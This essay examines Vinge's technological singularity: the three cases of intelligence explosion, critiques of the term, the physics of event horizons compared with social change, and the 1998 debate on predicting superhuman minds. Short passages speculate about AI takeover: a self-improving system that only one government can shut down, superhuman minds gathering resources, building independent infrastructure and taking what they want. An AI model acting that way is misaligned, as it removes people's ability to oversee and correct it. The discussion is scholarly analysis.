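Suppose a laboratory builds a mind slightly more capable than any human, which then improves itself by 2 percent a year. Its capability doubles every 35 years and grows about sevenfold in a century. Yudkowsky's strong claim fails here, because he expected progress at the speed of transistors. Good's version may still hold, since he argued that machines would leave human intelligence far behind but did not say how soon. Chalmers also allowed for an intelligence explosion without an explosion in speed. Such a slow case is conceivable. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip design and chip production. Feedback through chip production has the longest delays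 because it requires new factories.

Vinge would have called the slow case a singularity. In a 1998 discussion organised by the economist Robin Hanson, Vinge reduced his view to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left open whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. He recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 meeting had suggested that one version, in which people and their machines together form a larger mind, had happened centuries earlier. Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about their speed. Hanson was right that this left the concept with little content, but Vinge's second point still has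 some, because it would be false if people could understand a superhuman mind's inventions as readily as they understood the steam engine.

Technology might change very rapidly without anyone creating a superhuman mind, for example through molecular nanotechnology, which would build products atom by atom. Bostrom argued that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity. Vinge agreed, because he expected the tools and design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off. There would be no intelligence explosion, and the claim of accelerating change would hold only while the pace kept rising. People might well fail to foresee what was coming, but Vinge's reason for the prediction limit would not apply. Mark Twain could still understand the result, though it would take longer to explain to him than the present day would.

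In the remaining case, machines outperform every human researcher, but the economy barely grows. Output might rise by only 1 percent a year because factories take time to build and customers take time to change their habits. No one could tell from the growth figures alone whether the machines were rapidly redesigning themselves. If Vinge was right about superhuman minds, the prediction limit would apply from the day they existed. The claim of accelerating change would be false if measured by output, though it could still be true of some technologies.

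Machines could overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If humans stand at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 a year, the machines catch up after eighteen years, while their annual growth rate falls from 50 percent to about 5. Observers might still be surprised, because people notice differences near their own level more readily than those far below it.

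| Case | Intelligence explosion | Prediction limit | Accelerating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman mind improves itself slowly | Holds in Good's sense if the mind goes far enough; fails in Yudkowsky's strong sense | Applies | Unsettled |
| Change is very rapid, with no superhuman mind | Fails | Does not apply for Vinge's reason | Holds only while the pace keeps rising |
| Superhuman machines exist, but the economy barely grows | Unsettled | Applies | Fails for output; may hold for some technologies |

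"Applies" in the table means Vinge's condition is met, not that he was right about what follows from it. In the third case, an economist who watched only output could miss the event Vinge cared about most.

### The case for dropping the concept

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues for abandoning the concept of a technological singularity. It criticizes "singularitarianism", the view that a singularity is likely soon and that people should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless. According to the paper, the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and each option is bad for people who hold this view.

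In the literal sense, a technological singularity would require some quantity to become infinite or undefined. The author gives the usual examples from mathematics and black holes, and also describes water spiralling into a drain. A simple formula for the water's speed is *s* = *c*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre and *c* is a constant. At the centre, *r* is zero and the formula gives an infinite speed, which no real water has. The author concludes that such points are artefacts of the mathematics and that a literal technological singularity would probably be one too.

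The author thinks those who defend "singularity" as a metaphor for a radical transformation rely mainly on the claim that technology has accelerated and will keep accelerating. But the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, looks much like an exponential. The same data fit both curves, so the singularity is underdetermined, meaning the data don't show whether it or a rival hypothesis is correct. If the word means nothing, forecasts that use it are untestable and therefore pseudoscientific.

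In the 1998 discussion, Vinge said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name "singularity" and that he "certainly did not mean" it. He repeated the point in his 2005 talk. Kurzweil also wrote that growth would stay finite, although one of his milestone charts reportedly fits a curve that reaches infinity in 2029.

The metaphorical reading does more damage, but mostly to Kurzweil. Vinge's window of dates depended on the hardware trend, so doubts about the trend are doubts about his timing. They are not doubts about whether a superhuman mind would make the future unknowable. Nor does a levelling-off rule such a mind out. In the logistic equation that Sandberg gives,

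d*X*/d*t* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

*X* is the level reached, *K* is the ceiling and *r* sets the speed. While *X* is small, growth is nearly exponential at the rate *rK*. A ceiling of 100 with an *r* of 0.001 and a ceiling of 1,000 with an *r* of 0.0001 both give early growth of about 10 percent a year. Early data therefore give very little information about the ceiling, which could lie below human intelligence or far above it. This uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement, but the author's claim that the singularity hypothesis is probably false doesn't follow from it.

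Vinge took a greater risk of being proved wrong than most forecasters, which counts against the charge of meaninglessness. He gave dates, and he told Kelly that if his ideas were wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why the singularity couldn't happen.

The paper calls Chalmers's reading of the singularity "quasi-literal". Chalmers accepted that physical laws forbid infinite speed or intelligence, but argued that both might still go far beyond human levels in a short time. The paper objects that he must mean either a real infinity, which will never arrive, or a metaphor, in which case his reading has the metaphor's problems.

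This objection fails. Chalmers distinguished a strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence become infinite, from a core sense, in which machines that design better machines produce an intelligence explosion "whether or not" either becomes infinite. He used the core sense, and there is nothing half-hearted about it. Good's argument for it concerns what intelligent designers can do, so it doesn't need an exponential trend to continue. The author says it is hard to imagine an equally influential alternative to the argument from acceleration, but quotes Good's argument in full a few pages earlier, under the literal reading.

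The drain example also counts against the author's argument. The infinite speed is an artefact of the model, but the whirlpool is real, and water does speed up as it nears the centre. Sandberg made a similar point in 2009 when he warned against dismissing the technological singularity as unphysical. He quoted the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who regard an infinity in a model as a sign of "an important transition or change of regime" in the thing being modelled. Such a model can be a good guide to the years before the transition even if it is inaccurate for the last moments. This doesn't show that any particular model of AI progress is good. Thorstad's doubts about diminishing returns weaken Chalmers's argument much more than the trilemma does.

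The author's argument about the word itself is stronger. Tyler had already proposed replacing "singularity" with Good's "intelligence explosion", partly because no point on an exponential curve is special. Vinge himself liked "the transcendence", though he worried about its religious overtones. But dropping the word doesn't change the claims, and the author accepts that superhuman machines might still arrive. In *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, Ugar (2025) treats the singularity, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as one idea and dismisses all three as hype that distracts ethicists from present harms such as algorithmic bias. Thorstad is more careful and uses "the singularity hypothesis" only for the long runaway that he disputes. Even if he is right, a single superhuman mind that never improved itself could still be the start of Vinge's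 unknowable future.

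## What an event horizon is and how far it resembles rapid social change

### Who compared the singularity to an event horizon

Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole from the beginning, but the event-horizon analogy seems to have come from other writers. His 1983 column refers to the centre of the black hole, not its edge. The main explanation of the singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*, which Stephens (2015) quotes at length in *The Technological Singularity*, doesn't mention a black hole. In that passage, a survivor argues that almost every measure of progress had been growing exponentially, and that people would eventually have been able to reach any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction. The survivor cannot understand what they wanted fifty years after that.

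The 1993 paper doesn't contain the terms "event horizon" or "black hole". Vinge instead used the images of an "opaque wall", a slide "toward the edge", a shock wave and an avalanche.

Vinge came closer to the idea of a boundary in interviews. In 2003 he spoke to Blaschke of people "on our side of the singularity". He also told Lightspeed that the name came from the fact that only a few types of information get out of a black hole, which suggests a boundary too. In general relativity, an outsider can measure only the mass, spin and electric charge of a black hole that has settled down. The horizon hides everything else, so Vinge may have had the edge in mind in 1982 without naming it. But he was recalling a remark from thirty years earlier, and in his column a few months after that remark he used the centre of a black hole as the comparison.

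Brand had published the full comparison by 1999. He credited Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, explained what an event horizon is, and placed the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". A reader could easily have taken all of this to be Vinge's. In 2004 the novelist Bruce Sterling gave a sceptical talk called *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*, and a year later Kurzweil used the event horizon in *The Singularity Is Near*. By 2007 Yudkowsky was using "event horizon" as the name of Vinge's school. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity in June 2008, in which one editor wrote of a technological rampage that would "suck us beyond the event horizon". Andy Ross's abridgement of Vinge's essay in the same issue doesn't contain the phrase.

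Vinge used the phrase "event horizon" at least once, in a March 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. The interviewer brought up the "event horizon interpretation" of the singularity, and Vinge replied that he was probably more strongly "on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He seems to have accepted the comparison, but there is no good evidence that he introduced it.

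Journalists have since confused a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but a black hole's singularity is not at its edge. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* defines singularities in cosmology as event horizons.

### What happens at an event horizon

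The physicist Wolfgang Rindler coined the term "event horizon" in 1956 for a limit on what an observer in an expanding universe can ever see. The horizon of a black hole isn't made of anything, and a traveller would find only empty space there. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, its radius is

*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass and *c* is the speed of light. This comes to about 3 kilometres for each solar mass (the mass of the Sun).

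Inside the horizon, every path leads towards the centre, even that of a light ray aimed straight outwards. Getting closer to the centre is as unavoidable as getting older. Anyone who crosses the horizon can survive for at most π*GM*/*c*³, measured by a clock she carries.

Someone outside who watches a traveller fall in sees her clock slow down and her light redden and fade, and never sees her cross. If the traveller fell from rest a long way off and looks straight back as she crosses, distant clocks seem to her to run at half speed. Light from outside keeps reaching her after she crosses, but she can't send any back out.

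She also notices nothing special as she crosses, because a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity itself. She can only feel tides, the difference between the pull on her feet and the pull on her head. Across a body of length *L*, this difference is 2*GML*/*r*³, which equals *c*²*L*/*r*² at the horizon. Since the horizon's radius *r* grows in proportion to the mass, bigger black holes have weaker tides there. The table compares a black hole of ten solar masses, a typical remnant of a dead star, with one of 6.5 billion, about the mass of the one at the centre of the galaxy M87. It treats both as non-rotating.

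| | 10 solar masses | 6.5 billion solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the horizon | 30 km | 19 billion km, over four times Neptune's distance from the Sun |
| Tidal difference across two metres at the horizon | About 210 million m/s², or 21 million times Earth's gravity | About half a billionth of a m/s² |
| Longest possible time from horizon to centre | 0.15 milliseconds | 28 hours |

The smaller black hole would tear a traveller apart long before she reached the horizon. At the larger one's horizon, the tidal force would be more than ten thousand times weaker than what a person standing on Earth always experiences. She could cross without noticing and have up to 28 hours left to live.

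Crossing the horizon may not be uneventful. Quantum theory predicts that black holes give off faint radiation, called Hawking radiation, and slowly evaporate. In 2012 the physicists Ahmed Almheiri, Donald Marolf, Joseph Polchinski and James Sully pointed out a conflict. If information escapes in this radiation, the radiation leaving an old black hole must be fully entangled (linked in a specifically quantum way) with radiation that left earlier. But an uneventful crossing requires it to be fully entangled with something just inside the horizon, and it can't be fully entangled with both. They suggested that the horizon might be a "firewall" of high-energy particles that would burn up anyone who reached it. Physicists still disagree about whether firewalls exist, and no observation has settled the question.

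The position of an event horizon also depends on future events. Suppose a woman floats at the centre of a vast hollow shell of matter with the mass of 6.5 billion suns, and the shell is falling inwards. Its gravity cancels out inside, so she feels no pull. Once the shell has shrunk to a radius of 19 billion kilometres, no light from inside it can escape. Light takes about 18 hours to travel that far, so a flash she sends out less than 18 hours before that moment will reach the shell too late to escape. The event horizon therefore starts at the centre 18 hours early and grows outwards to meet the shell. Nothing near her changes when it starts. If huge engines stopped the shell before it reached the critical size, her flash would escape and no horizon would ever have existed. She can't find out which will happen by measuring anything around her.

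General relativity predicts exactly what a traveller would see and feel as she crosses the horizon, and it breaks down only at the centre. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution appears to divide by zero at the horizon, and for decades many physicists took this for a real singularity. In 1958 David Finkelstein showed that the problem comes from the choice of coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole although the ground there is ordinary.

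### Testing the comparison point by point

| At an event horizon | In rapid social change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is a sharp surface | A transition takes time and reaches places at different dates | Fails |
| Outsiders get no signals from inside | Nobody stands outside history | Fails |
| Someone inside can still see out | Later people can study earlier ones | Fits, but is true of any date |
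| Known laws forbid return | Return may be impractical, but no law forbids it | Fails |
| Theory still works at the boundary | Vinge expected existing models to fail there | Fails |
| A person in free fall notices nothing at the crossing | This depends on the route and on the person | Unclear |
| Tides are violent or negligible, depending on mass | Strain depends on how fast people must adapt | Unclear |
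| The boundary's position depends on later events | Whether a step was irreversible depends on later events | Fits |

The analogy's least serious failure is probably that the singularity would have no sharp surface. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, making the singularity "a period, not an event". Sterling thought there would be many singularities, on different schedules. Even Vinge's hard takeoff would last up to a hundred hours. But a blurred threshold could still be meaningful, just as historians usefully date the French Revolution to 1789 although it took years.

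The analogy needs an outside observer, because an event horizon exists only in relation to one. The obvious candidates are people who live before the singularity. They get no signals from the world after it, but nobody gets signals from the future. People in 1900 got none from 1950, so on this reading every date has an event horizon, and we learn nothing about superhuman intelligence from the comparison.

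Ordinary humans might also live alongside superhuman minds. Brand imagined some people riding new technology "over the event horizon into invisibility" while the rest feel its pull but can no longer see it. In physics, nothing that happens inside the horizon can affect anyone outside, but the people left behind in Brand's picture would share a planet, an economy and a power supply with whatever had gone ahead of them. Vinge worried about superhuman minds because they could affect everyone else, perhaps fatally.

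Distant aliens would at least be outside human history. Vinge told Blaschke that the mystery of the singularity in time was almost the "dual" of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in space. Light from a transformed Earth would reach alien telescopes just as light from the present Earth does, so no horizon would block their view, though they might not understand what they saw.

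A more basic problem is that an event horizon limits signals, while Vinge's limit on prediction comes from a lack of understanding. He repeated his goldfish example to Orban, this time about their own interview. A goldfish in the room would have received plenty of light and sound from the conversation but lacked a mind that could make sense of them. Physicists, by contrast, have a good theory of what happens just inside a black hole's horizon but can't receive signals from there. Vinge's 1993 description of the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded" therefore fits the centre of a black hole much better than the edge. The comparison he published in 1983 suited his argument better than the one people now attribute to him.

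Kurzweil had a different reason for thinking that people could see past the horizon, which was that Hawking radiation probably carries information about the interior. Many physicists agree that the information gets out. But nobody knows how to decode it, and a black hole of ten solar masses would take roughly 10⁷⁰ years to evaporate, so the radiation would be of little use to a forecaster. Kurzweil also wrote that densities at the horizon are just large enough to make it hard to see past, but there need not be any matter at the horizon. If the mass of the larger black hole in the table were spread evenly through a sphere the size of its horizon, it would be less than half as dense as air.

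Going back is also much more firmly ruled out in physics than in history. Nobody inside a black hole can move outwards even for an instant, whereas Greece lost writing for about four centuries after the palaces that employed its scribes collapsed in about 1200 BC. Vinge took the possibility of a general collapse seriously. He told Lightspeed that he had come to agree with another novelist, David Weber, that if anyone survived, some regions would recover nineteenth-century technology within a lifetime. Survivors would know what was possible and could mine the ruins for metal. If he was right, a society could go back across a technological threshold but might not stay back for long. Competition between countries could also make a return difficult and perhaps brief.

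Whether people would notice the crossing may depend on whether they became more intelligent themselves. When Vinge used the word "singularity" in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and intelligible to a participant, and "I intend to ride that curve." The traveller in free fall also notices nothing as she crosses the horizon, but that is because the laws of physics are the same on both sides, whereas Moravec expected to keep up by becoming more intelligent. Vinge (2010) reported the view that for people who did so, the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable" as earlier technological revolutions. People who stayed as they were would understand much less of what was happening.

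How easily people would recognize the singularity also depends on how it happens. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge expected it to be "very obvious". But in *IEEE Spectrum* he allowed that people could go on arguing about whether it had happened if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being. He thought an awakening of the world's embedded microprocessors would be harder to deny, because everyday objects would behave strangely.

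Brand used the tides near a black hole to describe how the pace of events seems to stretch people like taffy. The short post *The event horizon is near* likewise assumes that anyone who gets near a horizon is ripped apart. The figures above show that this is true only of small black holes. A small black hole kills a traveller violently in a fraction of a millisecond, while a very large one lets her cross the horizon gently and survive for a day, which loosely parallels the difference between fast and slow takeoffs. But tides can be calculated exactly from mass and distance, and nobody has a formula for how much change a society can absorb, so feeling strained by new technology is not evidence that a threshold is close.

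The comparison works best in that an event horizon's location depends on what happens later. Suppose that in March a company releases a self-improving system that only one government can shut down, and only until June. Everyone else has already lost control of the outcome. Whether they have also passed the point of no return depends on what the government does over the next three months, so nobody can settle the question by studying the world as it was in March. Klainerman's reading of the event horizon as a point of no return therefore has some merit here, even though no law of history rules out going back.

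Physicists get round this problem by using a local substitute, the apparent horizon. It marks where light rays aimed outwards stop spreading apart at a given moment, so physicists can calculate it without knowing the future. A society could also look for a local sign, such as whether operators can still turn a system off, but the sign may come late. In the shell example, the apparent horizon forms only when the shell reaches its critical size, 18 hours after the woman at the centre lost her last chance to escape.

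### Other pictures of the same change

An ordinary horizon on Earth is a better picture of everyday uncertainty about the future than an event horizon is. A person whose eyes are 1.7 metres above a calm sea can see about 4.7 kilometres. If she sails towards the horizon, it moves away at the same speed, so she never crosses it. If she climbs to 100 metres, she can see about 36 kilometres. Forecasting is often similar, in that people can see a certain distance ahead and the view moves forward with them. Moravec's plan to become more intelligent along the way is like climbing to see farther. *The event horizon is near* makes a similar point about black holes, where the horizon always seems to a falling observer to be still below her.

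The range of foresight could shrink without anyone running into a wall. If people can foresee only a fixed amount of change, doubling the pace of change halves the number of years they can see ahead. A range of forty years would become twenty, then ten, then five. The loss would be serious, but it would come from speed alone, which makes it closer to von Neumann's idea than to Vinge's. The comparison to an earthly horizon doesn't include the arrival of a new kind of mind on a particular date, as Vinge's idea does.

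In 1993 Vinge himself compared the singularity to a shock wave in a compressible flow, writing that it "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". Pressure waves travel through air at the speed of sound, so the air ahead of a slow aircraft starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. When a blunt object flies faster than sound, the air ahead is undisturbed until it meets a thin shock front, where it changes abruptly. The front is well ahead of the object at just over the speed of sound and moves closer as the object speeds up, so Vinge's description of the physics is accurate.

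In the shock-wave analogy, change becomes abrupt when it outruns the channels through which a society would normally hear about it and adjust. This is plausible and requires neither an outside observer nor a ban on return. The analogy is much weaker for the prediction limit, because engineers can calculate conditions behind a shock from those in front, using the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. For example, air that meets a shock head-on at twice the speed of sound comes out at 4.5 times the pressure and about 2.7 times the density. The analogy also has no moment of crossing, since the object never catches up with the shock it pushes ahead of itself.

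A phase transition, such as water freezing, has more of the features that Vinge wanted. The same molecules obey the same laws throughout, but a description that worked for the liquid no longer works for the solid. This is close to how Vinge explained the singularity in the 1998 discussion, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. Very pure water can also stay liquid well below its freezing point until a small disturbance makes it freeze. Similarly, Vinge wrote that the event that starts the singularity might surprise even the researchers involved, who had only been adjusting some parameters.

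Freezing can also begin in patches, which would fit Sterling's many singularities, and someone in the same room can follow it with a thermometer. It is reversible, so the comparison doesn't assume that people could never go back. The comparison's weakness is that it doesn't tell people what a society would be like after acquiring superhuman minds. They know what ice is like because they have seen water freeze many times, but they have never seen a society go through that change.

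Some analogies leave out the threshold almost entirely. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge borrowed Hanson's image of a shoreline, in which the land stands for tasks that only humans can do and the rising water stands for machines. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the twentieth century only an archipelago remained. The water might rise steadily for decades, and people could disagree about which flood was decisive. This image makes gradual change easy to imagine, but it treats machines only as replacements for people. It leaves out tasks that no human could ever have done, which Vinge thought would make the later world unintelligible.

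Vinge had long compared the singularity with the rise of humans among the animals, but by 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better comparison. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared within some millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could produce as great a variety of minds within decades, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest. The Cambrian explosion had no sharp boundary, and palaeontologists still disagree about what caused it and how sudden it was.

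## How much can be predicted beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge encountered the limit on prediction as a writer before he argued for it. He had wanted to follow "Bookworm, Run!" with a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and he once tried something similar. He later recalled the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers were in the same position. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, which he called an "opaque wall". Even interplanetary empires now seemed a matter for posthumans, as galactic empires once had.

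A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting, though, because a novel needs characters whose thinking readers can understand and a forecast doesn't. Astronomers can predict roughly what the Sun will do over the next five billion years without imagining its point of view.

Vinge (2007) put the claim in its most quoted form in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a seminar series on long-term thinking. He said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, and spent the rest of the talk on futures without a singularity. But he also made a vague forecast about life after a singularity, remarking that space settlement would probably be important, though "embedded in inconceivabilities".

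Some prediction may be possible even if the flatworm comparison is right. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, considered insects instead. They probably understand nothing, but their behaviour amounts to a working model of the world that includes humans. A butterfly that flees from every large animal will correctly flee from the occasional child with a net. Finney concluded that people might foresee a few simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. However, the butterfly's rule works only while humans behave like other large animals, so it doesn't help against insecticide.

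### From smarter minds to an unknowable future

Put as an argument, Vinge's case goes roughly like this:

1. To foresee what a mind will do, a forecaster has to work out which actions it will choose.
2. Anyone who could work out all the choices of a smarter mind could make the same choices, and so would be just as smart.
3. Therefore humans cannot foresee what a superhuman mind will do.
4. Once superhuman minds exist, their actions decide the course of events.
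5. Therefore humans cannot foresee the course of events.

The second premise is nearly a matter of logic, as Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue showed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that to build a machine that played chess better than they could, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided.

There are two exceptions. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a smarter player can't surprise them. And Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its moves by running a second copy of it, though that would have been more like watching the machine than forecasting it. To do the same for a machine that acts outside chess, they would also have needed a copy of the world it was acting in.

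The first premise is weak because people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport because he knows where his friend wants to go and trusts him to get there. Similarly, he would make the same poor guess at the next chess move whether the player was Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that Kasparov will win.

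### Knowing who wins without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for an observer's state of knowledge about a more capable mind. As the gap in ability grows, the observer becomes less sure of the mind's exact actions and more sure of their result. He rejected the conclusion that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

His main example is a chess game against Deep Blue. Before each of its moves, you write down how likely you think every legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. On any single turn, your forecast is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought was bad, you infer that the move is better than you realized, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you infer that it has blundered.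 Your forecast of the result therefore contains knowledge that isn't in your forecasts of the moves, namely that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win.

Someone who knows only two chess players' ratings can forecast the result of their game very well with no idea what moves either will make. According to *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent in the Elo system has an expected score of about 75 percent, counting a draw as half a win. With the usual formula, a 400-point gap gives 91 percent and an 800-point gap gives 99 percent.

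Some commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another noted that a thermostat set to 20°C lets people predict a room's temperature indefinitely, though not when the heating will switch on. The thermostat example is a good reply to anyone who finds Vingean uncertainty mysterious, but it also shows that such predictions depend on knowing the setting.

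The rules of chess define winning and confine play to the board. Yudkowsky (2015) observed in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A superhuman mind acting in the world might have goals that nobody knows and options that nobody has thought of. We could still justifiably predict that it would get what it wants, but that prediction would rule out almost no outcomes.

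Yudkowsky thought people could still make some predictions in that case. If explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved energy around efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so they could have expected to find something like it. By the same reasoning, people could predict that superhuman minds would probably gather resources, but not what they would do with them.

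### The 1998 debate over what limits such minds

If people can't rely on understanding a mind or knowing its goals, they can still look for constraints that would apply to any mind. Such constraints became the central issue when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open mailing-list discussion ran for two weeks in September 1998. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later republished eight of the comments as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

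Physical law was the least disputed constraint. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is unpredictable only if people must give every possible outcome the same probability. Nobody was certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but forecasters had good reason to favour Clinton heavily over Dole. Similarly, people can already rule out some futures. A superhuman mind presumably couldn't send signals faster than light. It also couldn't build a device that copies unknown quantum states, which two groups of researchers showed in 1982 from principles that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen argued that people can keep discovering such limits before anyone builds superhuman machines.

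Nielsen took another example from computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies an enormous circuit, and the task is to find its output. Theorists have proved that in the hardest cases, the time an ordinary computer needs grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, which no one had shown by 1998. Even without that claim, the example challenged Vinge's suggestion that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. Vinge conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

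These limits leave a great deal open. The speed of light, for example, can't be used to predict a government's tax policy. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

Several commentators thought economics could help predict what would follow superhuman intelligence. Max More, a philosopher and advocate of human enhancement, expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a brilliant mind would need money and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. Anders Sandberg added that advanced groups gain by trading with less advanced ones if each specialises, and that the faster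 a technology spreads, the harder it is for one group to stay far ahead. He pointed out that the United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

Such forecasts hold only while the minds depend on everyone else. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had claimed, much as More did, that those who passed through the singularity would still need the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that they would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. Trade is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Economists can show that both sides gain from voluntary exchange, but not that the weaker side earns enough to live on, or that the stronger side will trade when it could take what it wants.

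Selection is a different kind of constraint because it would apply to minds whose thoughts nobody can follow. If many minds compete for resources, those that neglect resources lose out, so an observer can predict something about the survivors. Nick Bostrom similarly predicted that some behaviour of competing agents would follow from economic rationality. The novelist David Brin applied similar reasoning to whole societies. He was confident that the future would not look like the film *Blade Runner*, because a world with massive technology and no improvement in accountability couldn't sustain itself. But Bostrom suspected that there might not be many competing agents. If one mind gains control of everything, an observer can no longer use selection to predict much about it.

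Bostrom therefore relied more on values. He argued that the people who build the first superintelligence can influence its values, and that its technology will let it shape the world to match them. The future then contains a small number of "tracks", each leading to the state ranked highest under some plausible set of values. To predict which one history will take, a forecaster needs to find out what the builders want. Bostrom granted that it might be very hard to compute what such a state would look like, or to imagine living in it. His approach also assumes that the builders make no serious mistake in giving the machine its values, and Vinge's doubts about control apply to that assumption.

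Bostrom also objected on more practical grounds that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. No action now would have foreseeable effects on it. Sandberg likewise thought the most overwhelming version of the idea was the most dangerous, because it ends discussion much as saying "It is the Will of God" does.

Other contributors were closer to Vinge. The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought that perhaps no lessons of history would be a guide after the mid-twenty-first century, except the rules of game theory and the laws of physics. Yudkowsky, then at the start of his career, doubted even game theory, since there might be no conflicting goals, scarcity or separate agents. He retreated considerably from this position in his later account of Vingean uncertainty.

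Hanson rejected the comparison with goldfish, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans have a general capacity for language and reasoning that lets them grasp the general nature of a more capable mind if it is explained to them. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between humans and superhumans to the gap between an old computer and a new one with more memory, not the gap between a wristwatch and a computer.

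They may well be right about what people could understand eventually, but a forecast has to be made in time. If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, the person would need more than eleven days to retrace one second of its thinking. By then the mind would have done the equivalent of about thirty thousand more years of human thinking.

Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured a strong version of unknowability, but he fell back on his milder claim that progress would become less understandable. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition, much as people depend on unconscious mental processes. He agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and wrote that doing so was "a matter of life and death" if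 the takeoff was soft.

This mostly satisfied Hanson, who concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that the world a billion years from now is very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

### Popper's older argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued decades earlier that nobody can predict the future course of history, for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. He was arguing against historicism, his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to discover laws of historical development and to prophesy from them. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarises, Popper claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". He argued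 that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. McDonough's reason for it is roughly that to predict a piece of future knowledge, a person would have to know it before coming to know it. A physicist in 1850 who predicted the theory of relativity in full would have discovered it. The Deep Blue example applies the same reasoning to chess moves, and both arguments have the same gap. People can't predict the content of a discovery, but they can sometimes predict that one will come or what it will be useful for. In 1990, the organisers of the Human Genome Project planned to finish in fifteen years. They didn't know what sequence they would find, but they finished slightly early.

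Popper thought his argument still allowed some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions. He denied only that anyone could foresee historical developments to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

If Popper was right, much of the unpredictability Vinge described is neither new nor tied to a particular date. People in 1800 couldn't foresee the effects of antibiotics or nuclear weapons, and people in every later period have faced the same limit. Superhuman minds would make discoveries faster, so the consequences would accumulate sooner. These minds would also face the limit, because a machine that could predict its own next discovery would already have made it. Popper applied his argument to calculating machines as well as to human scientists.

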